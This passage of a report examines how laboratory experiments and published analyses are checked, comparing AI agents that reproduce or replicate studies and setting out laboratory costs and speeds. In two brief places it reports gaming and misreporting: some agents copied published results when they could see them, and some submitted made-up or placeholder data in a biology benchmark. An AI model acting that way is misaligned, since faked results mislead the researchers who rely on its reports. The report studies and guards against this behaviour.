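Flaws in the assay also persist when an experiment is repeated. Eve's first team measured each gene's expression relative to a control gene, GUSB. If a drug halved the expression of GUSB, the expression of every unaffected gene in those cells would appear to double. The robot would find this apparent rise each time, and so would any other laboratory that used the same control. Measuring two or three unrelated control genes would expose the problem.

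### One protocol on several machines

The clearest comparisons between sites come from drug-safety testing. Some drugs block hERG, a channel that carries potassium out of heart cells, which can cause dangerous heart rhythms. Laboratories test for this block with a patch clamp, which measures the electric current through a cell's channels as the dose increases. Several companies sell machines that automate the test.

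*Cross-site and cross-platform variability of automated patch clamp assessments of drug effects* (Kramer, Himmel and colleagues, 2020) compared automated patch clamp machines at drug companies, contract laboratories and instrument makers. Even with automation, results varied between sites as well as between makes of machine.

*Multi-laboratory comparisons of manual patch clamp hERG data generated using standardized protocols* (2025) gives an idea of how much variation to expect. It pooled results from the same test done by hand in several laboratories, then removed the consistent differences between laboratories and between drugs. Estimates of a drug's potency still varied about fivefold, and from 3.4-fold to 9.6-fold depending on the laboratory. The paper calls this an approximation because the analysis assumed that all drugs vary equally, which the participants doubted. It suggests that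 a laboratory that has not measured its own variability should treat values within about 2.5-fold of an estimate as no different from it.

If one laboratory finds that 100 nanomoles per litre of a drug blocks half the current and another finds that it takes 200, the two results do not contradict each other. Single measurements this imprecise also could not support an AI's claim that one compound is twice as potent as another. Before seeing each other's data, two laboratories need to agree on how close their results must be to count as matching.

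Self-driving laboratories have had less testing of this kind. Yang and colleagues, for example, tried their experiment code only at Clio, the battery laboratory in Michigan.

### A workable order of checks

A laboratory can check an AI's claim in stages, starting with the cheapest. Robin's claim that ripasudil helps retinal cells take up beads is a good example:

| Check | What it could involve for ripasudil | What it can expose | What it can miss |
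|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs | Fresh cells on several days, with a fixed rule for which cells to count | Chance, or a mistake on one day | A mislabelled drug or a flawed assay |
| Changed method | Pieces of light-sensing cells instead of beads, and ripasudil from another supplier | A problem with the beads or the drug stock | Misidentified cells |
| Second site | Another laboratory with its own cells, drug and staff | Problems peculiar to the first laboratory | A mistake in the protocol that both follow |

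The fixed counting rule matters in this case because Robin and a human analyst had reached estimates that differed fourfold from the same experiment.

This order saves money because each stage leaves fewer claims for the next. Suppose, with invented prices, that repeat runs cost $100 per claim, a changed method $1,000 and a second site $10,000. If 50 of 100 claims survive the first stage and 30 survive the second, the total is $360,000, compared with $1 million for sending all 100 straight to the second site. The order is a default, and the laboratory should change the method first if the main worry is that a compound itself glows.

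Testing in stages also discards some true claims. If each of the three stages has 80 percent power and a single negative result ends the process, only about half of the true claims will survive. Power is also often lower than planned. The cancer project designed its replications to have at least 80 percent power to detect the effect reported in the original paper. If the true effect is half as large, power falls to about 29 percent, and getting back to 80 percent takes four times as many samples. Rerunning a failed check is therefore worthwhile before abandoning a promising claim.

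Replication projects provide little evidence about this kind of loss, since most of the effects they test are published positive results. In *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, Kane and Kimmelman (2021) compare preclinical research to a diagnostic machine for choosing which ideas go on to clinical trials. They point out that nobody knows how often it correctly screens out an idea.

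The second site should first run a positive control. For ripasudil, this could be Y-27632, the related drug that had already increased bead uptake.

Both laboratories should also agree in advance on which differences between them matter. In one of the cancer replications, the team could not get all the original cell lines and substituted others from the same type of tumour. Reviewers approved the plan without objection, but after the replication found no significant effect, they pointed to the cell lines as a likely reason. They may have been right, but it would take another experiment to find out.

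A test in a new cell line or a different species should come after these checks. Such a test shows how far the claim extends, but a failure is hard to interpret until someone has confirmed the original result.

### Who might pay

Researchers have little reason to repeat one another's work. Roper and colleagues note that replication studies are hard to fund and publish, and the original authors may resent them. Some of the original authors declined to help the cancer project and questioned whether replication was worthwhile. Universities and journals mostly reward new findings, so a young scientist who spends four years confirming someone else's result takes a career risk.

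The large projects have therefore depended on unusual funders. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation gave the cancer project $1.3 million, according to the Center for Open Science's *Reproducibility Project* overview. The Serrapilheira Institute, a private Brazilian foundation, funded the Brazilian initiative. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, helped fund Eve's study and has set aside part of some other programmes' budgets for independent verification. The Dutch and American science agencies have also run occasional replication schemes.

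Drug companies have the most direct financial motive to repeat experiments, because a false lead can waste the money they spend on a clinical trial. Bayer and Amgen tried to confirm published findings before building on them. Bayer reported succeeding 25 percent of the time and Amgen 11 percent. But they released very little about the findings they could not confirm, so other companies could still pursue the same false leads.

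AI developers could also pay, since a confirmed discovery is worth more to them than an untested one. Because they would have an interest in the outcome, an outside laboratory should choose which claims to test and publish every result. Errington and colleagues suggest concentrating the money on findings that attract further investment, because most papers influence very little later work. For an AI-generated drug candidate, it would be sensible to pay for replication at a second site just before the first animal study, when a failed replication can still save most of the money.

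## Repeating published analyses and studies with AI agents

Repeating a laboratory experiment takes materials and weeks of work, but rerunning its data analysis takes only the data, the code and a computer. AI agents can now do much of this reanalysis without help. Most of the evidence for this comes from the social sciences, where many journals require authors to post their data and code.

*Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) describes a typical procedure. The software finds the link to the data and code in a paper's PDF and downloads the files. It rebuilds the software environment the code needs, runs every script, and records every coefficient, the estimated size of a relationship between two quantities. It then reads the coefficients in the paper's tables, rounds the new ones to the same number of decimal places, and looks for exact matches. If too few match, it tries up to three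 rounds of repairs. A language model, Claude, interprets error messages and selects the next repair to try. Ordinary programs do all the calculations, so the same version of the software always gets the same numbers from the same files.

For a 2017 paper by Rueda on vote buying in Colombia, the software ran 25 scripts and matched 31 of 35 coefficients in under four minutes. The other four depended on survey data that a third party does not allow authors to post.

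If rerunning an analysis reproduces the published numbers, this shows that they follow from the data and code, but not that the data are accurate or that the method can answer the question. Rueda estimated how the size of polling stations affects vote buying by using the maximum size set by the election authorities as an instrumental variable. This works only if the maximum affects vote buying through the actual size of the stations and in no other way, which rerunning the code cannot test.

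Xu and Yang also reran 92 papers that use instrumental variables, and could reproduce the main estimates whenever they had the files. But these estimates were typically three times as large as those from ordinary regression. In studies without an experiment, the gap was widest where the instrument was weakest, as would happen if the method's key assumption were false. Many of these estimates may therefore be wrong even though they can be reproduced exactly.

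### Missing files and journal rules

Xu and Yang's main test covered 384 papers with 3,382 statistical models, taking eight papers a year from each of three leading political science journals between 2010 and 2025. They call this "full-paper replication", although it uses no new data. Of the 384 papers, 109 had no posted files and another 24 relied on restricted data. The software fully reproduced 237 of the remaining 251, or 94.4 percent, after repairing coding errors in ten of them.

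The journals tightened their rules in 2015 and 2016. Xu and Yang estimate that 29.6 percent of papers from before the change are fully reproducible, compared with 79.8 percent afterwards. They attribute much of the improvement to verification, in which a journal has someone rerun the code before it publishes a paper. Their comparison of journals only weakly supports this. The American Journal of Political Science introduced verification in 2015, and its rate since then is 84 percent. The Journal of Politics began requiring files at about the same time but did not verify them until about 2021, and its rate is 81 percent. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the requirement to post files may account for most of the improvement.

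The definition of a match also leaves some errors undetected. It ignores standard errors, which determine whether a result is statistically significant, so a paper could pass even if its standard errors were wrong. The software also compares every coefficient from the code with every coefficient in the tables, so a short number such as 0.02 could match an unrelated one by chance. People reviewed the failures. Reviewing a random sample of the successes would show how often this happens.

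### Teams with and without AI

In June 2026, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues reported in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams* that AI working largely alone had a much lower success rate. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published social-science results and find coding errors. Teams without AI reproduced 94 percent of results, and teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant reproduced 91 percent. Teams that left the work to ChatGPT with minimal oversight reproduced 37 percent, took longer and found fewer errors.

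The AI-assisted teams also found significantly fewer major coding errors than the teams without AI. This probably matters more than the small difference in reproduction rates, because code with a serious mistake can still produce the paper's exact numbers. The reason may be that people read code less closely once an assistant has got it to run, but the experiment wasn't designed to establish this.

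Brodeur and colleagues call 37 percent a likely lower bound on what AI can do, because models have improved quickly. The figure is hard to compare with Xu and Yang's 94.4 percent. Brodeur and colleagues used ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, whereas Xu and Yang built software for this one task and added a rule whenever a new kind of problem kept recurring. Xu and Yang also calculated their figure only for papers with usable files.

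### Rebuilding an analysis without its code

Rerunning a paper's original code repeats any mistake in it. A harder test is to hide the code and have an agent write its own from the paper's description. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues tried this in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (April 2026) with 48 social-science papers that people had already reproduced. One model extracted the methods and made copies of the tables with the numbers removed. A separate agent then had to fill in the tables using the extracted methods and the data. In early versions, agents that could see the published results often copied them, so the team kept the papers out of reach and checked the agents' code for numbers that did not come from the data.

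The best agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 running in OpenCode, a program that lets a model read files and run code. It got the sign right for 91 percent of the coefficients it produced, compared with 68 percent for always guessing "positive". More than 80 percent of its coefficients fell within the original 95 percent confidence interval. But it produced only 81 percent of the coefficients in the tables, so it got the sign right for about 74 percent of the total. The same model running in a different program got the sign right for only 78 percent of the coefficients it produced, so scores depend on the surrounding software as well as the model.

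The largest source of mismatches was vague or inaccurate descriptions in the papers. One paper did not explain that the code 200 in its data stood for the Democratic Party. Claude assumed the code was 100, while GPT-5.4 guessed correctly. A human reader with only the paper and the data would also have had to guess.

Kohler and colleagues ran two of the agents three times on 20 papers. The overall grade for a table usually changed by no more than one letter, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly from one run to another. A mismatch in a single run is therefore weak evidence that a paper is wrong. Several runs that agree with each other and disagree with the paper would be stronger evidence, unless the agent misreads the paper in the same way each time.

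### Biology studies from raw data

Biology analyses often involve far more data and many more steps. *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) describes a benchmark from Edison Scientific, a company where several of Robin's developers now work. Its 20 tasks are based on published studies and have an average of 67 gigabytes of raw data each. An agent receives the data, the research question and instructions on which methods to use. Across the 20 tasks, it must produce 138 outputs, such as tables of genes that became more or less active. Software compares each output with the published version. An output passes if it is close enough to preserve the main biological meaning. The team set this threshold with help from experts.

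In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score of 13 models, at 48 percent. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. The leaderboard on Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) page now includes newer models. Gemini 4 Argon leads with 52.3 percent (October 16), followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 51.5 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 with 50.2 percent (both September). The benchmark has only 20 tasks, so chance could explain differences this small.

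Large files caused the most trouble. In the full paper by Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026), the August models averaged 36 percent on tasks with less than 100 gigabytes of data and 10 percent on larger ones. They also did worst on outputs that needed three or more steps, passing 24 percent. Early errors may build up, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the models passed 44 percent of the outputs that needed two steps and only 30 percent of those that needed one. Later outputs may sometimes be easier to match, because a table of gene counts can differ from the published one in many small ways and still lead to much the same list of affected genes.

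Some agents also submitted made-up data. A separate AI model reviewed the records of each run and labelled what had gone wrong, and "synthetic or placeholder outputs" were especially common in low-scoring runs. This label covers harmless placeholders as well as invented results, so its frequency does not show how often agents tried to deceive. The benchmark can catch both because it compares outputs with a published table. New research has no such table, so someone would have to trace the numbers back to the raw data, as Kohler and colleagues did.

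### Three tests of social science

All these benchmarks treat the published result as the right answer. A research programme called SCORE examined how often that is reasonable in the social sciences. DARPA paid for it, and according to The New York Times (2026), the original idea was a kind of credit score for research, which AI would assign. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes how 865 researchers worked from a sample of 3,900 papers, published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. Different groups of papers went through three tests:

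| Test | Data | Analysis | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Original | Original | 143 | 54% matched precisely, 74% at least approximately |
| Robustness | Original | Each analyst's own choice | 100 | 34% of reanalyses found nearly the same effect, 74% reached the same conclusion |
| Replication | New | As close to the original as practical | 164 | 49% found a significant effect in the original direction |

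In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers but could get it from the authors for only 24 percent. They counted a result as approximately reproduced if the new numbers were within 15 percent of the old ones and any p-values within 0.05. When analysts had both the data and the code, 91 percent of papers met this standard, compared with 38 percent when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. In total, the researchers at least approximately reproduced 105 of the 600 papers, or 17.5 percent. The true share is probably higher, because they did not test every dataset they had found.

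For the robustness test, at least five analysts examined each paper's data separately, using whatever methods they thought reasonable. Only 2 percent of their analyses pointed to the opposite conclusion, but 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive. A paper's result can therefore reproduce perfectly and still depend on which reasonable method the analyst chose.

AI models can do this kind of reanalysis too. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave 180 SCORE studies to three models in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the paper's conclusion in 80 percent of the studies for which it produced a usable result, GPT-5.5 in 81 percent and GLM-5.1 in 83 percent. The models recovered nearly the same effect size much less often, in 24, 34 and 31 percent of studies, respectively.

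On 82 studies that people had also reanalysed, Opus 4.7 agreed with the paper's conclusion 95 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the people. The higher rate doesn't show that the model was more accurate, because a program that endorsed every claim would score 100 percent. The model also had the paper and instructions to test the paper's specific claim, while the people were free to take a different approach. Agreement is a reasonable goal when checking for reporting errors, but a poor one when checking whether a conclusion holds under other methods.

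### What the new data showed

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The success rate was 49 percent, close to the cancer project's 46 percent, although the two projects used different criteria. Thirteen ways of defining success gave rates from 29 to 75 percent.

The effects were also smaller in the replications, where the median correlation was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with the other, so this share fell from about 6 percent to 1 percent. Some decline was likely, because the team chose only positive results to replicate.

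A failed replication may not rule out a smaller effect. The median replication had a 99.6 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. A study needs about 330 participants to have that chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25. With the same number, it would have only about a 44 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10. About 40 percent of the replications found no significant result, and some of these may therefore have missed real but weak effects. Another 10 percent found a significant effect in the opposite direction, which is harder to explain this way.

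It can also be unclear what counts as the same test. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama to test a claim about political behaviour. A new study could use Obama again, or it could use the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on whether the claim was about Obama, presidents or leaders in general.

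### Agents that attempt a replication

An agent that replicates a study has to find new data as well as analyse it. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether agents can do this on 19 SCORE studies for which people had found suitable data online or in archives. It graded 1,568 separate points, from understanding the claim and finding data to running the analysis and interpreting the result.

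Finding data was the weakest step. For 12 of the 19 studies, GPT-5 found at least one of the sources that the human team had used, but it found all of them for only three. It may have found other usable data, but the grading did not count it. Nguyen and colleagues supplied the right data and the human team's code for the later steps, so a failed search did not end the attempt.

With this help, GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human teams in 15 of the 19 cases, or 79 percent. The paper gives two conflicting counts of how many studies had replicated, but its scores fit only a 14-to-5 split. Always giving the more common verdict would have matched the human teams 14 times. The scores imply that GPT-5 instead matched them on all five of the rarer cases and ten of the other 14. GPT-5 agreed with the human teams less often when it had to write the code itself.

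### Predicting which studies will replicate

Good forecasts could help people decide which studies to repeat first. SCORE collected human forecasts through two projects, one in which people bet on the outcomes in a market and another in which small groups discussed each paper before giving their estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, by Mody and colleagues, compares both sets of forecasts with 37 replications. The market was typically right 73 percent of the time and the discussion groups 68 percent. The Center for Open Science gives higher figures, 76 and 78 percent, because it reports the best-performing measure for each method.

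SCORE's three AI systems did worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that their estimates modestly resembled those of human experts but did not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not. The systems used older methods, such as simulated betting markets and models based on features of a paper.

The Center for Open Science has since run a public contest for newer systems. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

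Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it does not. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, and lower scores are better. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* compares the three rounds:

| Round | Claims | Teams that scored better than 0.25 | Replication rate of the top-rated fifth of claims | Replication rate of the bottom-rated fifth |
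|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2025) | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points higher than the bottom fifth | About half |
| 2 (early 2026) | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 (from April 2026) | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

The first two rounds both used claims from SCORE, and teams could train their systems on the first round's results before the second. The third round used claims about health behaviour from a different project, so the drop may mean that some systems had learned patterns specific to SCORE. It could also be partly chance, since the third round had only 41 claims.

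The results probably overstate how well the systems perform, because the comparison uses each team's best-performing model in each round. A team that enters several models is likely to have one that does well by luck, and nobody could have known in advance which one to trust. Scoring only one model per team, named beforehand, would avoid this.

In *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, the Center for Open Science says that models need to score consistently below 0.20 to be practical for evaluating research. A forecaster who always gives a study either a 72 or a 28 percent chance of replicating, and is right as often as those numbers imply, would score about 0.20. Such a forecaster would be roughly as accurate as the human forecasters in SCORE, who misjudged more than a quarter of the studies.

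## What experiments cost and how fast they can go

An AI agent can rerun a published analysis in minutes, but a new laboratory test usually takes days, and a test on patients can take years. AI can speed up experimental science only if it shortens these tests or reduces the number a project needs.

### Where the time goes

Ginkgo Bioworks sells experiments online through Ginkgo Cloud Lab. In July 2026, it charged $39 per sample to make a protein in a cell-free mixture and measure the yield, with results in 6 to 11 days. The GPT-5 run used the same general method, and its mixtures took about 20 hours to make the protein. If that is typical, making the protein takes up 8 to 14 percent of the turnaround. The rest is probably spent preparing materials, waiting for machines, measuring and analyzing.

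Automation shortens some parts of a test far more than others, and it can greatly shorten analysis. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that took 5 minutes to find which genes differed in activity between samples. Two specialist facilities reported needing 10 to 12 hours for the same kind of job.

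Speed gains in machine work vary more. One robotic chemistry system in the review took 72 hours instead of 120 to make 20 compounds. Another ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times faster than a chemist who needs half a day for each. Hebenstreit and colleagues attribute such gains mainly to running samples in parallel and around the clock, since the robot does not necessarily finish any one sample sooner.

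Robots do not shorten the wait for supplies, which can be long. One protein-engineering project took six months, including shipping delays. The researchers thought better planning could cut this to two months, and that continuous operation could cut it to one or two weeks.

Designing an experiment can take longer after automation. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, says in NPR's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* that she used to rush the design because she still had all the pipetting to do. Now that a robot does the pipetting overnight, she spends more time on the design. The extra time is probably worthwhile if it prevents a wasted run.

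Work also stops between steps. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) describes projects that stall until someone analyses the data, designs the next experiment or books time at another facility. A closed loop can remove most of these pauses because software starts the next step as soon as the previous one ends.

Repairs still depend on people. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or a lack of powder can halt work at night. Scientific American reports that the robots can't always reset themselves, so a graduate student gets an alert, logs in from bed, checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem. A fault that can't be fixed remotely has to wait until someone arrives.

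Long procedures make faults hard to avoid. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, calculates that if each of 100 steps works 99 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, only 37 percent of runs finish without a fault. If each step works 99.9 percent of the time, 90 percent of runs do. For this reason, Gregoire, Zhou and Haber, in *Combinatorial materials synthesis*, recommend counting how many materials a machine makes per human intervention as well as per hour.

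### From a plate to a patient

Automation can't shorten the wait for cells to grow, chemicals to react or patients to respond. This wait gets longer as a test gets closer to the outcome people care about. Dario Amodei, a biophysicist by training who now runs the AI company Anthropic, points out in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that culturing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and human experiments often take years.

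Costs rise too, though prices for different kinds of test are hard to compare. For cell studies, the Salk Institute's *Scheduling & Rates* lists a kit that measures gene activity in individual cells at $22,481, including sequencing. For animal studies, the cancer replication project's average cost per completed experiment is a rough guide. For clinical trials, an executive at the drug company Recursion estimates that they take "70 cents out of the dollar" in drug development, according to MarketBeat.

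| Test | Time for one cycle | Cost | A claim it can check | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate assay | 6 to 11 days from order to result | $39 per sample | This recipe makes more of this protein | Ginkgo Cloud Lab |
| Cell study | Days to weeks | About $22,500 for one single-cell kit with sequencing | This drug changes gene activity in these cells | Time: Amodei; cost: Salk Institute |
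| Animal study | Months or more | About $30,500 per experiment, including some without animals | This drug shrinks this tumour in mice | Time: Amodei; cost: the cancer replication project |
| Clinical trial | Often years | About 70 percent of the cost of developing a drug | This drug helps this kind of patient | Time: Amodei; cost: MarketBeat |

Some trials are quicker. In a phase 2 trial for people with an inherited disease, Recursion measured a drug's effect on growths in the gut after 13 and 25 weeks. The 25 weeks cover only each patient's time in the study, not the time the company took to plan the trial, get it approved and recruit patients.

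### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer scientist Gene Amdahl described how much a program speeds up when only part of it can run faster. Liang applies the same formula to work with AI:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/N]

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that can be sped up, and N is how many times faster that work becomes. If experiments take 40 percent of a project's time and AI makes everything else instant, the project still takes 40 percent of its original time, so the speed-up is 1/0.40, or 2.5.

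Faster robots help only up to a point, because some experimental time is unavoidable waiting. Suppose experiments take 40 percent of a project's time and AI makes all the other work instant. If half of the experimental time is waiting and robots make the other half ten times faster, the project takes 22 percent of its original time, a speed-up of about 4.5. Infinitely fast robots would raise the speed-up only to 5. If AI made the non-experimental work ten times faster instead of instant, the speed-up with the original robots would be about 3.6.

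Hebenstreit and colleagues do a similar calculation for a three-year biomedical project, with 24 months of reading, planning, analysis and writing and 12 months in the laboratory. Three of the laboratory months are biological waiting. With very advanced AI, they assume that the mental work goes 100 times faster and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times faster:

24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months

The project now finishes in a tenth of the time, and the three months of waiting make up 83 percent of that time. Even if everything else were instant, the speed-up could not exceed 12-fold.

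The estimated speed-up depends heavily on the amount of waiting. Eight senior biomedical researchers told the team their projects had lasted 72 months on average, with about 20 of those months in the laboratory. If half of the laboratory time were unavoidable waiting, the same assumptions would give a speed-up of 6.6 instead of 10. Seven of the eight also thought a 25-fold speed-up was too high for carrying out experiments. The group is small and was judging a hypothetical technology, but these researchers know where the time went in their own projects.

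A large speedup in one step can produce a much smaller speedup in the whole project. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Publish Faster & Cheaper with a Cloud Lab* puts the time to a scientist's first publishable data at 24 hours, compared with three months in a traditional laboratory. That is about 90 times faster, but the time to publish a paper falls only from 1.96 years to one year. Emerald sells the service and provides the underlying study only on request, so even the twofold gain may be optimistic.

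*The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* describes a potential hundredfold acceleration from autonomous systems. Such claims should be read with care, because a project can finish 100 times sooner only if the steps that don't speed up take less than 1 percent of the original time. This may be true of a search for a better dye mixture, but not of a study that has to follow mice for three months.

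### When more robots help

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays the same. Liang also mentions Gustafson's law, a counterpoint from 1988, which assumes that people use extra capacity to do more work in the same time. Laboratories can benefit a lot from extra capacity when their questions are independent. If each of 100 drugs needs a two-week cell test, a laboratory with enough robots can test all 100 in two weeks.

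It is harder when each experiment depends on the previous result. Then the total time is roughly

number of rounds × (waiting time + samples per round / samples the robots handle per day)

Suppose a project needs six rounds of 1,000 samples, the cells need 14 days in each round, and the robots handle 500 samples a day. The project takes 6 × (14 + 2), or 96 days. Ten times as many robots would reduce this to about 85 days. Choosing better experiments, so that the project needs three rounds instead of six, would reduce it to 48 days.

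A laboratory can sometimes finish in fewer rounds by testing more samples in each one. For example, suppose it wants to find the lowest of 1,000 possible doses that kills a bacterium, and each test takes a night. If it tests one dose at a time and halves the remaining range each night, it needs ten nights. If it tests 31 evenly spaced doses at once, the first night narrows the range to about 32 doses and the second night finds the answer. It uses 62 samples instead of ten, but saves eight nights.

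This works because the researchers know from the start which doses they might have to test. Often, though, researchers need the result of one experiment to choose the next. Robin's developers had to find out which drug increased retinal cells' uptake of beads before they could test how that drug affected the cells' gene activity. More robots would not have removed that dependence, although they could have run both tests on many drugs, with most of the results discarded.

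The GPT-5 run was also much slower than biology allows. Its rounds averaged about a month each, although the protein took less than a day to make. Large batches, changes of ingredients and busy machines probably account for much of the difference, which suggests that better organisation could speed up such projects considerably.

Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, thinks AI could also shorten the time it takes research groups to learn of each other's results. In Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, he describes 100 AI scientists that each pursue a different hypothesis about Alzheimer's disease and exchange raw data every day. Human groups usually learn of each other's results a year or two later, when a paper comes out, and seldom see the failed experiments. Daily sharing could prevent many repeated failures, but it could also spread one laboratory's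 systematic error to all 100 projects.

### What large laboratories run and what they cost

Recursion has some of the highest throughput in drug discovery. Scientific American reports that its Salt Lake City laboratory runs up to 2.2 million experiments a week, while Recursion says up to 2 million. Robots photograph cells in plates with 1,536 wells each. If each well counts as one experiment, 2.2 million experiments fill about 1,430 plates. At 2 million a week, the laboratory could run 50 million experiments in the 25 weeks that patients spent in Recursion's trial, but none of them would show whether the patients improved.

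The claim that the A-Lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher is harder to interpret, because Scientific American does not say what the human researcher was doing. A laboratory that never closes works 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a person with a 40-hour job. The remaining factor of about 24 would have to come from handling more samples at once or spending less time on each. The 100-fold figure also leaves out the human checking that follows.

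Even higher throughput is possible for simple samples. Gregoire and colleagues made about 400,000 materials a day by printing mixtures of metals onto glass plates with an inkjet printer and heating as many as 200 plates a day. But when a new material needs an ink that isn't already in the printer, they rate the method poorly on latency, the time between requesting a material and getting it. Latency matters most in a closed loop, where each result determines the next request.

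Gregoire and colleagues also explain why fast synthesis did not revolutionise materials discovery as researchers in the field had hoped in the late 1990s. There can be billions of possible recipes, and working through one billion would take 274 years at 10,000 a day, or almost seven years at 400,000 a day. No single production method can make every relevant material. Most technologies also use several materials together, so a good catalyst or semiconductor may still perform badly in a device.

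Ginkgo aims for variety instead at its Boston laboratory. In a May 2026 interview with Fattorini for Pharmaceutical Technology, Kelly said that the laboratory had 70 robots and about 90 laboratory devices, and ran 80 to 100 protocols on a busy day, around 30 of them different. Kelly told Sequoia Capital that variety is the hard part, because engineers have to connect many instruments that have poor software and teach robots to handle liquids as different as water and syrup.

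The US government is paying for a larger version at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State. Ginkgo Bioworks (2025) announced a four-year contract worth up to $47 million to build an automated system for growing and studying microbes. SynBioBeta reports that the system will have 97 robots. According to EMSL's *Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC)*, the facility will have more than 100 instruments and shorten some experiments from years to months or weeks. But construction began only in October 2026, and researchers cannot use the facility until fiscal year 2029.

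Scientific American reported that the US energy secretary opened the $47 million system in December 2025, but it probably confused that system with a smaller Ginkgo system at the same site. The smaller system has 18 devices and cost $4.66 million, according to an earlier announcement by Ginkgo Bioworks (2025). It began operating in January 2026, according to PNNL (2026).

Customers who can't afford their own system can rent time on someone else's. Besides the $39 test, Ginkgo Cloud Lab offers to make and purify a protein without cells for $149 to $159 per sample. Using bacteria to make the protein costs up to $199 per sample and can take three weeks. A test that detects a molecule by mass costs $44 per sample, but setting it up for a new molecule costs $799 and takes two to three weeks. Including setup, the price is about $204 per sample for five samples and about $46 per sample for 500.

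Emerald Cloud Lab charges by subscription. Its sample quote from June 2020 comes to $30,295 a month after discounts and includes 300 hours on the more advanced instruments. That works out to about $101 an hour if a customer uses all 300 hours, or about $1,010 an hour if they use 30. Materials are extra, at the manufacturers' list prices.

### Why reagents come to dominate the cost

In most laboratories, people and buildings cost far more than chemicals. Kelly estimates that reagents, the substances an experiment uses up, account for less than 5 percent of research spending at drug companies and the US National Institutes of Health. Kelly expects them to account for about 90 percent of spending in an efficient robotic laboratory.

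Some of this change comes from labour. Oregon State University's *CQLS Service Fees* lists laboratory labour at $85 to $128 an hour, while outside users pay $40 for half a day on instruments such as a plate reader. An hour of labour therefore costs two to three times as much as half a day on the instrument. A robot that does the pipetting removes much of the labour cost, but not the cost of the chemicals for each well.

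Equipment also costs less per experiment when it is in use more of the time. Kelly says that typical laboratory instruments are used less than 20 percent of the time, and that sharing them in an automated laboratory could raise this to about 70 percent. For example, if the $47 million system had 100 instruments and lasted ten years, each hour of instrument use would cost roughly $27 at 20 percent utilisation and $8 at 70 percent, before maintenance and staff.

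Kelly also claims that robotic laboratories can produce ten times as much data per dollar, but this doesn't quite fit the estimates for reagents. If an experiment costs $100, including $5 of reagents, the laboratory would have to cut its other costs from $95 to about 56 cents to make reagents 90 percent of the total. That would give 18 times as much data per dollar. With a tenfold gain, reagents would be only 50 percent of the total. Ginkgo sells these robots, so both numbers are better read as goals than as measurements.

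In some fields, materials already make up most of the cost of an experiment, even without full automation. For the single-cell kit that costs $22,481 with sequencing, the Salk Institute charges $2,090 to prepare a run. If robots did all the preparation for free, the total price would fall by less than 9 percent. Small automated laboratories still need skilled staff. According to Scientific American, a $1 million system that isolates microbes from cattle at the Innovative Genomics Institute in California has one automation engineer and one microbiologist.

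Once reagents are the largest cost, a laboratory can save money by using less of them, finding cheaper ones or running fewer experiments. Shetty argues in ManufacturingTomorrow that cheaper ingredients for making protein let a laboratory collect more data for the same money. Smaller reaction volumes use less reagent but can change the result, as in the GPT-5 run, where the smallest wells had low yields.

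### Is intelligence or testing the limit?

In the best-known essay arguing that AI could speed up biology, Amodei predicts that powerful AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which can run as millions of copies and direct laboratory work. Nobody can check the forecast yet, because the 5 to 10 years begin only when such a system exists.

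Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year, often new tools for measuring or changing living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than long experiments. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Since many such discoveries don't depend on one another, Amodei thinks AI could work on them in parallel and make them at least ten times as often.

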